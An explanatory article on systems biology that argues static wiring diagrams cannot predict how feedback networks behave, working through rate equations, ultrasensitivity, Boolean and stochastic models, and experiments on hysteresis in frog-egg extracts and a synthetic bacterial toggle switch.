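# Why static wiring diagrams do not show how feedback networks behave

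## What a wiring diagram states and what it leaves out

In cell biology, a wiring diagram shows a cell's genes and proteins, with lines between them to mark which acts on which. Systems biologists usually start from such a diagram to work out how the parts behave together, but it leaves out how strongly and how steeply each part responds to the others. Suppose a signal causes a cell to make a protein, R. R activates a second protein, E, and active E speeds up the making of R. Tyson, Chen and Novak (2003), in *Sniffers, buzzers, toggles and blinkers*, used this loop to show how a cell can pass a point of no return. As the signal grows, R stays low until the signal reaches a critical strength, then jumps to a high level and stays there even if the signal fades. If the two proteins respond to each other differently, R can instead rise and fall smoothly with the signal, and the diagram is the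 same in both cases.

### Arrows and loops

By the usual convention, an arrowhead means that one component activates another, and a blunt-ended line means that it inhibits the other. Neither mark shows the chemistry involved. *Functional Motifs in Biochemical Reaction Networks* (Tyson and Novák, 2010) lists four ways for one protein to activate another: it can make the cell produce more of the other protein, slow that protein's breakdown, bind to it to form a working complex, or alter the finished molecule, often by attaching a phosphate group (phosphorylation). Inhibition works through the same four routes in the opposite direction. So the enzyme Wee1, which turns off a partner enzyme by adding a phosphate, gets the same blunt-ended line as Mdm2, which brings about the destruction of the protein p53. The difference matters when the inhibition is reversed, because another enzyme can remove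 a phosphate, while a cell that has destroyed its p53 has to make more.

Drawing conventions also differ between authors. In a figure of *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs*, solid arrows stand for production and breakdown and dashed arrows for control. In Tyson and Novák's large map of cell signalling, dashed lines mark interactions that may not exist. *Conceptual Modeling in Systems Biology Fosters Empirical Findings* cites a finding by Kitano and colleagues that a single arrow symbol could be read in four ways, and adds that the correct reading of an informal diagram depends entirely on what the reader already knows.

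*Models in biology* describes three mathematical models from 1991 that differed even though all were loosely based on experimentalists' informal diagrams. The models concerned MPF, a pairing of the protein cyclin with an enzyme called Cdc2 (or Cdk1) that pushes a cell into division. In all three, cyclin leads to MPF, but the modelers disagreed about what "leads to" meant and whether MPF helps to make more MPF. Norel and Agur treated cyclin as a catalyst for MPF production and had MPF boost its own production. Goldbeter also treated cyclin as a catalyst but left out the boost. In Tyson's model, cyclin is an ingredient that binds to Cdc2 to form an inactive version of MPF, and active MPF speeds up the activation of the rest through another enzyme, Cdc25.

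A feedback loop is a closed chain of influences, such as the one from R to E and back to R. Its sign is the product of the signs of its links, with plus for activation and minus for inhibition. R and E activate each other, so their loop is positive, and a rise in R leads to a further rise in R. Two proteins that inhibit each other also form a positive loop, since minus times minus is plus. A rise in one lowers the other, which then inhibits the first less, so the first rises further. BAX and BCL, which have opposite effects on whether a cell kills itself, are such a pair. The loop between p53 and Mdm2 is negative because p53 raises the level of Mdm2, and Mdm2 causes p53 to be broken down. A rise in p53 therefore leads to a fall in p53.

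### Settling, oscillating, switching and adapting

A network is at a steady state when the amounts of all its components stay constant because the cell makes each one as fast as it removes it. The state is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if a small disturbance grows, as with a pencil balanced on its point. In the cell-cycle model of Tyson and colleagues, for example, a small newborn cell is in a stable steady state with very little MPF activity, and it cannot start copying its DNA until it has grown.

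An oscillation is a rise and fall that keeps repeating with nothing outside the network driving it. If nearby states return to the same rhythm, it is called a limit cycle. MPF oscillates in extracts of frog eggs, and in a growing cell it can go from a steady state to oscillation. In a model in *Time-keeping and decision-making in the cell cycle*, low MPF is the only stable behaviour while the cell is small. The cell stays in that state as it grows, until at a size of about 0.85 (in the model's units) the state disappears and MPF begins to cycle. A value like this, at which the kind of behaviour changes, is called a bifurcation.

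People use the word "switch" loosely. A response is graded if a slightly stronger signal gives a slightly stronger response, and reversible if a given signal strength produces the same response whether the signal is rising or falling. A response can be very abrupt and still be both. Tyson and colleagues compare that case to a buzzer, which sounds only while someone presses hard enough and stops at the same pressure at which it started. A true switch has two stable steady states under the same conditions (bistability), so its present state depends on its past. Often it turns on at one signal strength and off at a lower one, an effect called hysteresis. The bacterial genes for digesting lactose behave this way. Some switches never turn back. Frog oocytes, which are immature eggs, mature irreversibly in response to the hormone progesterone, and programmed cell death is presumably irreversible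 in the same way.

Adaptation is a temporary response to a lasting change. Bacteria move towards food and away from poisons, which is called chemotaxis. A sudden rise in an attractant triggers a response that fades even though the attractant is still there. Our sense of smell adapts in much the same way, which is why the title of Tyson and colleagues' review includes the word "sniffers".

### What the arrows do not carry

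All of these behaviours depend on quantities, but the usual wiring diagram shows connections and their signs. It omits how much of each component there is, how fast each process runs, the shape of each response, the delays, how two inputs to the same component combine, and the network's starting state.

A wiring diagram does not show how much of each protein is present. Frog-egg extract contains more Cdk1 than cyclin, so newly made cyclin binds Cdk1 at once, and the supply of cyclin determines how fast the two form complexes. If Cdk1 were scarcer than cyclin, adding cyclin would have little effect, but the diagram would be the same.

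The speed of each step and the way a protein combines its inputs often matter together. Suppose a protein X activates Z directly and also activates Y, which in turn activates Z. If Z needs both X and Y, a brief pulse of X has no effect on Z, because Y does not have time to build up. How long the pulse must last depends on how fast the cell makes Y. Mangan and Alon proposed that this arrangement protects a cell from noise. If either X or Y were enough, the brief pulse would activate Z. Tyson and Novák worked out that two links meeting at one protein can produce 14 of the 16 possible logical functions of two inputs if the signs and strengths of the links can vary. Fixing the signs rules out many of these functions, but a diagram with two activating arrows still doesn't show whether the protein needs both inputs or only one. Living tissue depends on such details. For example, the protein β-catenin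 promotes growth when a cell has lost contact with its neighbours but still touches the material around it, as at the edge of a wound. A cell loose in the bloodstream has lost both contacts, and its β-catenin stays off.

The Hill exponent is a standard measure of the shape of a response. At an exponent of 1, a signal must grow 81-fold to take the response from a tenth of its maximum to nine tenths. In frog-egg extracts, MPF phosphorylates both Wee1 and Cdc25, and the fitted curves that Tyson and Novák show have exponents of 3.5 and 8. At those exponents, covering the same range takes about a 3.5-fold increase in signal for Wee1 and about a 1.7-fold increase for Cdc25, but a wiring diagram shows each phosphorylation as a single line.

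Two networks with the same wiring can behave differently if their responses differ in steepness. Tyson and Novák modeled two proteins that inhibit each other, with a number σ that sets how steep the responses are. With σ at 7, the pair has two stable states, on and off, whenever the signal is between 0.08 and 0.46. When they lowered σ below about 5, the two states merged into one and the response became graded. Pairs of proteins that activate each other, as R and E do, lost their switch in the same way. The starting state also matters. With σ at 7 and a signal of 0.3, the pair is on if the signal has recently been above 0.46 and off if it has recently been below 0.08.

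A wiring diagram can leave out whole steps, and the delays they cause are the easiest omission to overlook. In a diagram, p53 and Mdm2 look like a loop of two parts. According to Tyson and colleagues, a negative loop of two parts cannot sustain an oscillation; it swings a few times and settles. Yet p53 and Mdm2 do oscillate under the right conditions. Tyson and Novák suggest that the loop is longer than it looks, because the cell takes time to make the proteins and to move them between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. *From Observational Biology to Functional and Computable Models of Living Systems* reports that after DNA damage, repeated pulses of p53 can allow a cell to resume dividing, while a sustained high level makes it more likely to stop for good, though researchers have established this only in particular cell types and conditions. Purvis and Lahav (2013) reviewed a growing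 number of such cases, in which the timing of a signal carries information that its presence alone does not.

### The argument for equations

Tyson and colleagues concluded from omissions like these that the dynamics of the cell's networks are "impossible to understand by intuitive reasoning alone", and that informal diagrams with some hand-waving are too imprecise for a reliable account. They proposed writing a rate law (a formula for the speed of a process) for every arrow and simulating the network on a computer. *A Dynamical Paradigm for Molecular Cell Biology* (Tyson and Novak, 2020) argues that biologists now know so much molecular detail that it overwhelms their intuitions about how a network will respond, under normal conditions or under stress. Tyson (2026) made this case again in a talk with the same title.

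It is probably too strong to say that the behavior of feedback networks is impossible to explain in words. Tyson and colleagues explain their oscillators clearly. An activator builds up, its inhibitor follows and forces it down, the inhibitor fades, and the activator can rise again. But a reader cannot know beforehand that this explanation is correct, because the same components running at different speeds could settle slowly into a steady state, and an equally fluent explanation would fit that outcome. The wiring does limit the possible behaviors. For example, Tyson and Novák note that two positive loops sharing a component can have several steady states but cannot oscillate. Theorists disagree about how far such limits reach.

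In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the experimental biologist Lazebnik (2002) described the limits of a catalogue of parts and connections. He studied how cells kill themselves, in a field that was publishing some 10,000 papers a year and, in his view, growing more confused with each one. So he asked how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio. They would buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see when the music stops. The resulting catalogue would sometimes be enough to find the fault, for instance if one part were visibly burnt. But a radio also has parts that someone must tune, and if several of them are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections will show it.

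Lazebnik accepted engineers' circuit diagrams, which use symbols that every engineer reads in the same way and give the key value of each part, such as the capacity of a capacitor. He called the biologist's version, with a favourite protein in the middle and two-way arrows to everything else, "useless for a quantitative analysis" even when it makes overall sense. He conceded that his radio parable may exaggerate the failings of purely experimental work. It also leaves out a practical problem, which is that the maker of a radio knows the value of every capacitor, whereas biologists often lack the equivalent values for a cell. *Cell cycle commitment in budding yeast emerges from the cooperation of multiple bistable switches* notes that experimenters rarely measure the constants in a cell's rate laws directly, and a simulation needs every one of them. Lazebnik answered the complaint that biologists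 know too little for equations by arguing that only a formal description will make clear what they ought to measure.

### What the drawings are good for

Wiring diagrams are still worth drawing. Tyson and Novák, who have spent their careers on the equations, call the identification of the cell's components and their basic relationships the grand accomplishment of molecular cell biology between 1980 and 2000. Modellers need to know that a protein exists before they can write a rate law for it. Pollard, an experimental cell biologist, wrote in *No Question about Exciting Questions in Cell Biology* (2013) that the field knew many of the molecules and how they interact but did not yet understand most of the dynamics. A diagram also records evidence, at least when its author marks the doubtful links.

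A wiring diagram is above all a guide to experiments, because it shows which loops someone could break. For example, cells destroy themselves with enzymes called caspases, and the diagram of cell death includes a positive loop in which caspase 3 activates caspase 6, which activates caspase 8, which activates caspase 3. Eissing and colleagues proposed that this loop makes the decision to die a switch, while Bagci and colleagues credited a different, longer loop. Albeck and colleagues then presented evidence that neither loop matters to the response, and they explained its suddenness without bistability. Zhang and colleagues accepted the same group's evidence that two proteins, SMAC and cytochrome c, escape abruptly from the mitochondria (the compartments that supply the cell with energy) in dying cells. But they still believed that a bistable switch must control that release, and they placed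 it at an earlier step, among proteins that include BAX and BCL.

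## Turning arrows into rate equations

The rival accounts of cell death are hard to compare as drawings, so a modeller has to write equations for each one and compare the results. *Modeling of signaling networks* (Neves and Iyengar, 2002) describes the usual way of doing this, which begins with deciding where the model starts and stops, because the cell itself has no such boundary. To study how a cell activates MAP kinase, an enzyme that relays growth signals, the paper suggests treating Ras, a protein a few steps upstream, as the input and leaving out whatever activates Ras.

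The modeller then lists the quantities that change and writes an equation for each, setting its rate of change equal to production minus removal. For the loop between R and E, with S as the signal, Tyson and colleagues wrote the equation for R as

dR/dt = k0·Ep + k1·S − k2·R

where dR/dt is the speed at which R changes, Ep is the amount of active E, and k0, k1 and k2 are constants. A description of the loop in words can leave out the removal of R, but without the last term R could only increase. Adding the two production terms means that the cell makes some R if either S or active E is present. If it needed both, the modeller would multiply them, as in k·Ep·S. The constants matter too. In this example k0 is 0.4 and k1 is 0.01, so a unit of active E contributes forty times as much as a unit of signal.

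The modeller also needs a starting amount for every quantity and a value for every constant, which can come from published measurements, from fitting the model to data or from a guess. A computer can then simulate the network by calculating how fast each quantity is changing, updating each one over a small time step, and repeating. Neves and Iyengar compare the result with experiments. They take disagreement to mean that the mechanism is wrong or incomplete, which at least helps to show what to measure next, and agreement to mean that the mechanism is likely to be valid. Agreement is probably weaker evidence than that, because a model with many adjustable constants can match the data even if its mechanism is wrong.

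### One diagram, two rate laws

Suppose one enzyme phosphorylates a protein and another removes the phosphate. The signal S is the strength of the phosphorylating enzyme. If the total amount of the protein is 1, Rp is the phosphorylated fraction and 1 − Rp is the unphosphorylated fraction. Tyson and colleagues wrote two different sets of equations for this diagram.

The simpler set uses the law of mass action, under which a reaction's speed is proportional to the amounts of the substances that take part. With both constants set to 1, the equation is

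dRp/dt = S·(1 − Rp) − Rp

At steady state the two terms are equal, so the phosphorylated share is Rp = S/(1 + S). Raising S from 0.9 to 1.1 increases Rp from 0.47 to 0.52.

The other set uses the Michaelis–Menten rate law, which allows for the time an enzyme spends holding the molecule it works on (its substrate). The enzyme and substrate bind to form a complex, which either falls apart again or releases the finished product. If the complex quickly reaches a level at which it forms as fast as it disappears, the reaction's speed is

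V·X/(Km + X)

where X is the amount of free substrate, V is the enzyme's top speed, and Km is the amount of substrate at which it runs at half that speed. When X is far below Km, the speed rises in proportion to X, as in mass action. When X is far above Km, nearly every enzyme molecule is busy and more substrate makes little difference. The enzyme is then saturated. Tyson and colleagues set Km to 0.05 for both enzymes, which gives

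dRp/dt = S·(1 − Rp)/(0.05 + 1 − Rp) − Rp/(0.05 + Rp)

Now the same rise in S moves the phosphorylated share from 0.27 to 0.72. The steady states for a wider range of signals are:

| Signal S | Share phosphorylated, mass action | Share phosphorylated, saturated enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The difference comes from how soon the two reactions balance. Under mass action, each newly phosphorylated molecule slows the forward reaction, which has less substrate, and speeds up the reverse one, so a small shift restores the balance. Saturated enzymes hardly respond to such shifts. At S = 1.1 the phosphorylating enzyme has a top speed of 1.1 and the dephosphorylating enzyme a top speed of 1, so phosphorylated protein accumulates until the faster enzyme starts to run out of unphosphorylated protein.

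Goldbeter and Koshland (1981), in *An amplified sensitivity arising from covalent modification in biological systems*, solved for the steady state in general. In the notation of Tyson and colleagues, the phosphorylated share is

G(u, v, J, K) = 2uK / (B + √(B² − 4(v − u)uK)), with B = v − u + vJ + uK

This is the Goldbeter–Koshland function, where u and v are the maximum rates of the phosphorylating and dephosphorylating enzymes, and J and K are their Km values divided by the total amount of the protein. The last column of the table uses u = S, v = 1 and J = K = 0.05.

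Goldbeter and Koshland named the effect zero-order ultrasensitivity. A zero-order reaction is one whose speed does not depend on the amount of substrate, and by "ultrasensitivity" they meant any response steeper than that of an ordinary Michaelis–Menten enzyme. Under mass action, the cycle's response has a Hill exponent of 1, so the signal S must rise 81-fold to take the response from a tenth to nine tenths of its maximum, whereas S only has to double when J and K are 0.05.

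The effect also produces a threshold. With J and K at 0.01, raising the ratio of u to v from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the phosphorylated share from about 1% to about 4%, but raising it to 1.2 increases the share to about 95%. When Goldbeter and Koshland simulated a gradual rise to 1.2, the modified protein stayed scarce for a while and then increased abruptly.

Tyson and colleagues used the same function for E in its loop with R, writing Ep = G(k3·R, k4, J3, J4). This assumes that E adjusts at once when R changes. If E adjusts slowly, the modeller must give it its own differential equation.

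### Whether the rate law fits the cell

Experimenters have observed zero-order ultrasensitivity outside the cell. According to *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, the earliest evidence came from isocitrate dehydrogenase, a bacterial enzyme inhibited by phosphorylation. In experiments with components purified from *E. coli*, the enzyme's phosphorylation followed the predicted S-shaped curve.

It is less clear how often the effect occurs in living cells. Kim and Tyson (2020), in *Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks*, note that the Michaelis–Menten law is accurate only if total enzyme is much smaller than total substrate plus Km. Enzymes that process small molecules such as nutrients usually meet this condition, since their substrates are typically about a thousand times more plentiful. In signalling, though, the substrate is itself a protein and is often about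 as plentiful as the enzyme. Martins and Swain (2013), in *Ultrasensitivity in Phosphorylation-Dephosphorylation Cycles with Little Substrate*, found that in budding yeast the enzymes frequently outnumber the proteins they act on.

Goldbeter and Koshland had foreseen the problem. They calculated that the response stays steep if each enzyme is a tenth as abundant as the target protein, but becomes much shallower if they are equally abundant. Kim and Tyson simulated every binding step of a phosphorylation cycle and found that the steep response disappeared as they added more of the dephosphorylating enzyme, although the Michaelis–Menten equations still predicted it. In other cases, those equations predicted a bistable switch where none was possible.

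Tyson had relied on this rate law for most of the examples in the 2003 review. The steep curves there follow from the equations, but they are not evidence that a particular cell responds that steeply. To correct the rate law, Kim and Tyson count the substrate bound to the enzyme along with the free substrate, which gives a slightly longer formula that is generally accurate for any ratio of enzyme to substrate.

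### On/off models and counted molecules

Boolean models treat each component as either on or off, so they do not need the rate constants that biologists often lack. A rule built from AND, OR and NOT gives each component's next state from the present states of its regulators. *Boolean modeling of mechanosensitive epithelial to mesenchymal transition and its reversal* describes a network of 150 components and 630 links, assembled from findings in 479 papers. The modellers would have preferred to derive the rules directly from measurements of single cells over time, but such data were not available.

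But a Boolean model leaves out amounts and timing. For the phosphorylation cycle, both sets of equations reduce to the rule "Rp is on if S is on", so the model loses the difference between the two columns of the table. The result can also depend on the order in which the model updates its components. Suppose two proteins inhibit each other and both start on. If the model updates them together, each turns the other off, then both come back on, and they keep switching on and off indefinitely. If it updates them one at a time, whichever is updated first turns off and the other stays on. A cell is unlikely to keep two proteins in perfect step, so the repeated switching is almost certainly an artefact.

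Differential equations have a different weakness. They treat amounts as continuous quantities. In a mass-action cycle with S = 1 and 10,000 molecules of the protein, about 5,000 are phosphorylated at any moment, give or take 50. With only 10 molecules, the average is 5, but the typical deviation is about 1.6, or a third of the average. Stochastic simulation counts individual molecules instead. It gives each reaction a probability per unit of time and uses random numbers to decide which reaction happens next. The modeller has to know the rate constants and roughly how many molecules a cell contains, and has to run the simulation many times to see the range of outcomes.

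Random variation can produce behavior that differential equations do not predict. *Stochastic amplification and signaling in enzymatic futile cycles through noise-induced bistability* (Samoilov, Plyasunov and Arkin, 2005) examines cycles in which two enzymes undo each other's work, as in the phosphorylation example. The differential equations for such a cycle have a single steady state, but when the number of enzyme molecules fluctuates, the cycle can spend most of its time near one of two levels and jump between them. Noise can also move a network between steady states that the equations do predict. Tyson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Becskei and others engineered yeast proteins to activate each other. The cells had two steady states, as expected, but they jumped from the low one to the high one by chance, which ordinary differential equations would not predict.

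In *Stochastic focusing*, Paulsson, Berg and Ehrenberg (2000) accept that noise can also make a threshold less sensitive, but argue that it increases sensitivity in other mechanisms.

Ordinary differential equations also treat the cell as a well-stirred container in which any molecule can reach any other. When location matters, Neves and Iyengar recommend equations that include space, which need further data, such as how fast each protein diffuses.

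### Converting maps automatically

Biologists have drawn maps of hundreds of components, and several groups have tried to convert these maps automatically into models that can be simulated. An earlier project, Path2Models, turned signalling maps into files that held the connections and their signs but no logical rules, so nobody could simulate them without adding rules. *Automated inference of Boolean models from molecular interaction maps using CaSQ* (Aghamiri, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, CaSQ, that supplies the rules. CaSQ first merges duplicate entries, such as the inactive and active forms of a protein, if the inactive form has no other role. It then treats a reaction as on if all its reactants are on, all its inhibitors are off and at least one of its catalysts is on. A component is on if any reaction that produces it is on.

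The program needs a default rule for how activators combine. Aghamiri and colleagues chose OR because a map rarely records whether a target needs two activators together. They expected modellers to correct the exceptions by hand.

CaSQ converted five maps, with between 125 and 1,361 components, in less than six seconds each. Two of the maps already had hand-built models, including one for the activation of mast cells, which are immune cells involved in allergy. When Aghamiri and colleagues switched off either of two enzymes in the CaSQ version of the mast cell model, it gave the same results as the hand-built one. But the hand-built model had 18 stable states, and the CaSQ version had 524,288. Aghamiri and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the CaSQ version's larger number of inputs. Its total is exactly 2 to the power of 19, the number that 19 inputs would produce if each could be on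 or off independently. On the 30 components that the two models share, the hand-built model had nine distinct states. The CaSQ version reproduced three of them exactly and came within one or two components of the other six. But it had 43,392 states on those components, and the map does not show which of them a real mast cell occupies.

The other comparison, of the pathways around MAP kinase, went less well. Of six known biological results, the CaSQ version reproduced three, partly reproduced two and failed on one. Two of the three successes are incomplete tests, because the model had no component for one of the conditions involved (the receptor EGFR in one case and DNA damage in the other). The failure was on a basic result, that overactive Ras can keep the enzyme ERK switched on. In the CaSQ version, ERK stayed off.

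Later users have had to add their own information. *Metabolic reprogramming in Rheumatoid Arthritis Synovial Fibroblasts* started from a map of 720 components, drawn from 575 publications, that combined findings from several cell types, tissues and fluids. Modelling one cell type requires deciding which of those findings apply to it. *Hybrid computational modeling highlights reverse warburg effect in breast cancer-associated fibroblasts* used data and manual curation to adapt the network to these fibroblasts and set its starting state, then checked the model's behaviour against published experiments. *Building a modular and multi-cellular virtual twin of the synovial joint* used a method that finds the states in which a converted model settles and tests them against gene-expression data. CaSQ can now also write its rules to spreadsheets, in a format that *TabularQual* introduced so that people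 can annotate and correct them.

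## Checking whether a network is a switch

A modeller can tell from the equations alone whether a network as small as the loop between R and E is a true switch. Tyson and colleagues do this by plotting the speeds of production and removal against R. The loop has a steady state wherever the two lines cross.

As before, production is k0·Ep + k1·S and removal is k2·R. The constants are k0 = 0.4, k1 = 0.01, k2 = k3 = 1, k4 = 0.2 and J3 = J4 = 0.05. With these values, half of E is active when R is 0.2, and the active share changes steeply around that point. The review prints the removal term as k2X·R, but the loop has no component X, and the term was probably copied by mistake from the network listed just before it. With k2·R, the review's constants produce the switch it describes.

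### Counting the crossings

Suppose there is no signal. Removal is a straight line that rises in step with R, and production is an S-shaped curve that levels off just below 0.4. The two cross three times, at R = 0, R = 0.2 and R = 0.38, so the loop has three steady states. To find out which of them are stable, the modeller compares the two speeds at points between the crossings and above the last one:

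| R | Production | Removal | What R does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | falls |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 | rises |
| 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | falls |

R falls to 0 if it starts below 0.2 and moves to 0.38 if it starts above 0.2. The states at 0 and 0.38 are therefore stable. The state at 0.2 is unstable because a small push in either direction carries R further away. The loop is bistable even with no signal, and its state depends on where R started.

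The slopes at each crossing give the same answer. At R = 0.2, a small increase in R raises production 5.5 times as much as it raises removal, so the increase grows. At the two outer crossings, it raises production only about a tenth as much as removal, so the increase dies away. *Feedback Loops in Biological Networks* (Franco and Galloway, 2015) uses the algebraic version of this test, which also works for networks with too many components to plot. It replaces each curve with its tangent at the steady state (linearization) and calculates whether small disturbances grow or shrink. For two genes that activate each other, with every RNA and protein decaying at the same rate, this calculation shows that a steady state is stable if the product of the slopes around the loop is less than 1.

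The modeller then repeats the count for other signal strengths. A signal of strength S adds 0.01·S to production at every value of R, so it raises the whole production curve without changing its shape.

| Signal S | Low stable state | Unstable state | High stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 11 | none | none | 0.50 |

Plotting these steady states against S gives the signal-response curve. It has two stable branches with a branch of unstable states between them, whereas a graded response would give a single line.

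### How a steady state disappears

As the signal S grows, the low stable state and the unstable state move towards each other. They meet at R ≈ 0.147 when S reaches about 10.1, and above that signal neither exists. On the graph of speeds, the production curve rises until it just touches the removal line there, then separates from it. R then climbs to the one remaining steady state, near 0.49. When a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish like this, the change is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

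When the signal is lowered again, R stays on the high branch, falling only to 0.43 at S = 5 and 0.38 at S = 0. The high branch also ends in a saddle-node bifurcation, but in the equations this occurs at a signal of about −8.8, and the signal in a cell cannot be negative. That is why Tyson and colleagues call this loop a one-way switch.

Near the bifurcation, the jump is also slow to start. Just above the critical signal, production barely exceeds removal as R passes 0.147, so R hardly changes for a long time and then rises fast. The slowest part of the climb has a speed of 0.009 per unit of time at S = 11 and less than 0.001 at S = 10.2. An experimenter can look for this delay, which gets longer as the signal gets closer to the threshold.

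### The same arrows with a weaker link

The constant k0 sets how strongly active E boosts the making of R. Changing it leaves every arrow in the diagram as it was, but it changes the kind of response:

| k0 | Turns on at S of | Turns off at S of | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.1 | never | one-way switch |
| 0.2 | 13.0 | 7.5 | toggle switch with hysteresis |
| 0.05 | no jump | no jump | graded and reversible |

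With k0 at 0.05, the production curve is too shallow to cross the removal line more than once. Removal rises by 1 for each unit of R, while production rises by at most about 0.7. So there is one steady state at every signal, and R rises and falls smoothly as the signal changes. The loop becomes bistable only when k0 is above about 0.073, and irreversible above about 0.29. A biologist who knows that R activates E and that E promotes R still needs an estimate of k0 to tell which row of the table applies.

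How fast E responds matters much less here. If E were slow, R would take longer to reach its steady states, but the positions and stability of those states would be the same.

### Predicting hysteresis in frog eggs

The best-known test of this reasoning concerns MPF, the cyclin–Cdc2 pair that starts cell division (mitosis). MPF activates Cdc25, which activates MPF, and it inhibits Wee1, which inhibits MPF, so it is in two positive loops. In *Numerical analysis of a comprehensive model of M-phase control*, Novak and Tyson (1993) turned a diagram of these loops and the breakdown of cyclin into ten differential equations with 31 constants.

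To see what the positive loops do by themselves, they removed the making and breakdown of cyclin from the model and asked how much MPF would be active at each fixed amount of cyclin. The curve was N-shaped. At intermediate amounts there were two stable states, one with most of the MPF inactive and one with most of it active, and an unstable state between them. The mostly inactive state disappeared once the amount of cyclin reached about a quarter of the amount of Cdc2. This accounted for a threshold that Solomon and colleagues had measured in 1990 by adding cyclin to frog egg extracts.

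The curve also implied a second, lower threshold that nobody had measured. An extract that already had active MPF should stay active until cyclin fell to that level. In Goldbeter's rival model, a delayed negative loop drives the cycle, and MPF responds steeply but reversibly to cyclin, turning on and off at the same level. Both models agreed with the 1990 measurement, so distinguishing them required starting with active MPF and measuring the cyclin level at which it turned off.

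In *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts* (2003), Sha, Moore, Tyson and colleagues checked for a switch in frog egg extracts. An egg extract normally makes its own cyclin and then destroys it, so the experimenters had to control the amount. They added cycloheximide, a drug that stops the extract from making protein, and supplied a form of cyclin B that the extract cannot break down. They also added sperm nuclei, whose appearance under the microscope shows whether the extract is in mitosis or in interphase, the stage between divisions.

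All the extracts were in interphase when they received the indestructible cyclin. Some received the drug at the same moment and could enter mitosis only if the added cyclin was enough to push them in. Others received it an hour later, after they had made their own cyclin and entered mitosis. They then destroyed that cyclin and could stay in mitosis only if the added cyclin was enough to hold them there. The results, by concentration in nanomolar (nM), were:

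| Added cyclin B | Drug added in interphase | Drug added in mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nM | interphase | returns to interphase |
| 24 nM | interphase | stays in mitosis |
| 32 nM | interphase | stays in mitosis |
| 40 nM | enters mitosis | stays in mitosis |

At 24 and 32 nM, an extract's state depended on its history, as the 1993 model had predicted and Goldbeter's had not. One weakness of the design is that the second group had an extra hour to make other proteins, including a form of Cdc25. Sha and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every extract received the drug at the start and a degradable cyclin drove some of them into mitosis. They report, without showing the data, that the threshold for leaving mitosis was still two to three times lower than for entering it.

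Sha and colleagues tested two more predictions. One was that unreplicated DNA, which stops a cell from dividing too early, works by raising the cyclin threshold. In extracts with DNA that could not replicate, the threshold rose from 40 nM to between 80 and 100 nM. The 1993 model was partly wrong about the cause, though. It assumed that unreplicated DNA acts on the enzymes that reverse MPF's effects on Wee1 and Cdc25, but later work showed that it acts through another enzyme, Chk1. When Sha and colleagues allowed for this by doubling Wee1 and halving Cdc25 in the model, it gave a threshold of 90 nM.

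The other prediction was that extracts would take longer to enter mitosis near the bifurcation. Earlier experimenters had reported that the lag before MPF became active did not depend on the amount of cyclin. Sha and colleagues found that extracts took 60 minutes to enter mitosis at 40 nM cyclin, 45 minutes at 50 nM and 30 minutes at 60 nM or more. The extra delay appears only within about 20 nM of the threshold, which is probably why others had missed it. Novak and Tyson had warned that the delay would make measured thresholds for turning on too high, because an extract that needs two hours to switch looks as if it will never switch if the experimenter stops after one.

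James Ferrell's laboratory did a similar experiment in the same year. Its *Bistable Switches and Cell Cycle Oscillations* reports that MPF activity rose sharply above about 70 nM of cyclin and did not fall sharply until cyclin dropped to about 40 nM. Both thresholds are higher than those of Sha and colleagues, but their ratio is much the same. Batches of purified cyclin differ in activity, and one of Sha and colleagues' own batches switched extracts on at only 19 nM, so comparing absolute thresholds between laboratories is probably not very informative.

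Sha and colleagues also adjusted the model before comparing it with their data. They set the total Cdc2 to 80 nM and cut two rate constants by 40 per cent, because their cyclin seemed less active than the batch used for the earlier estimates. A match in the exact position of a threshold is therefore weaker evidence than the gap between the two thresholds. Ferrell's group later left less room for adjustment by measuring every constant in a simpler model except the ratio of Wee1 activity to Cdc25 activity. With that ratio set to 0.5, which they consider reasonable, the model gave a hysteretic curve close to the measured one.

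Hysteresis shows that some bistable mechanism is at work, but not that the diagram is complete. *Two Bistable Switches Govern M Phase Entry* describes another such mechanism, built from different proteins. In a pathway reconstructed from purified parts, it took more MPF activity to start the phosphorylation of a test protein than to maintain it. This happens because the pathway's proteins and PP2A:B55, an enzyme that removes phosphates, inhibit each other. Results from an extract also do not always carry over to the whole egg. According to the Ferrell Lab, an intact frog embryo needs the loops through Wee1 and Cdc25 for its first division cycle but not for the next eleven.

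### Building a switch from two genes

In a frog egg the modeller has to take the network as it is. Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, built their own, which let them change one strength at a time. They put two genes into bacteria, each of which makes a protein (a repressor) that shuts off the other gene. If u and v are the amounts of the two repressors, their equations are

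du/dt = α1/(1 + v^β) − u

dv/dt = α2/(1 + u^γ) − v

Here α1 and α2 are the rates at which the cell makes each repressor when nothing blocks its gene, and the exponents β and γ set how steeply each gene responds to the opposing repressor.

Suppose both rates are 10. If both exponents are 1, the only steady state has both repressors at 2.7, so the pair is not a switch. If both exponents are 2, there are three steady states. Two are stable, with one repressor at 9.9 and the other at 0.1, and the third is unstable, with both at 2. The pair can be a switch only if at least one exponent is above 1.

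The rates also have to be roughly balanced. With both exponents at 2 and α1 at 10, the pair is bistable only when α2 is between about 5.4 and 33. Outside that range, the same repressor dominates whatever the starting state.

Gardner and colleagues built six versions of the circuit on plasmids (small rings of DNA). Four paired the Lac repressor with a heat-sensitive repressor from a virus, and two paired it with the Tet repressor. The chemical IPTG disables the Lac repressor, and heat or a second chemical disables its partner, so a temporary treatment can switch the circuit into either state. They also added a gene for a fluorescent protein, which glows when the partner repressor dominates.

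The bacteria grew with IPTG for six hours and then without it for five. In five of the six versions, the cells kept glowing after the IPTG was gone. Seven hours of heat or of the second chemical turned the glow off, and it stayed off after that treatment ended. In a longer test, the pTAK117 version kept its state, whether glowing or not, for 22 hours of growth.

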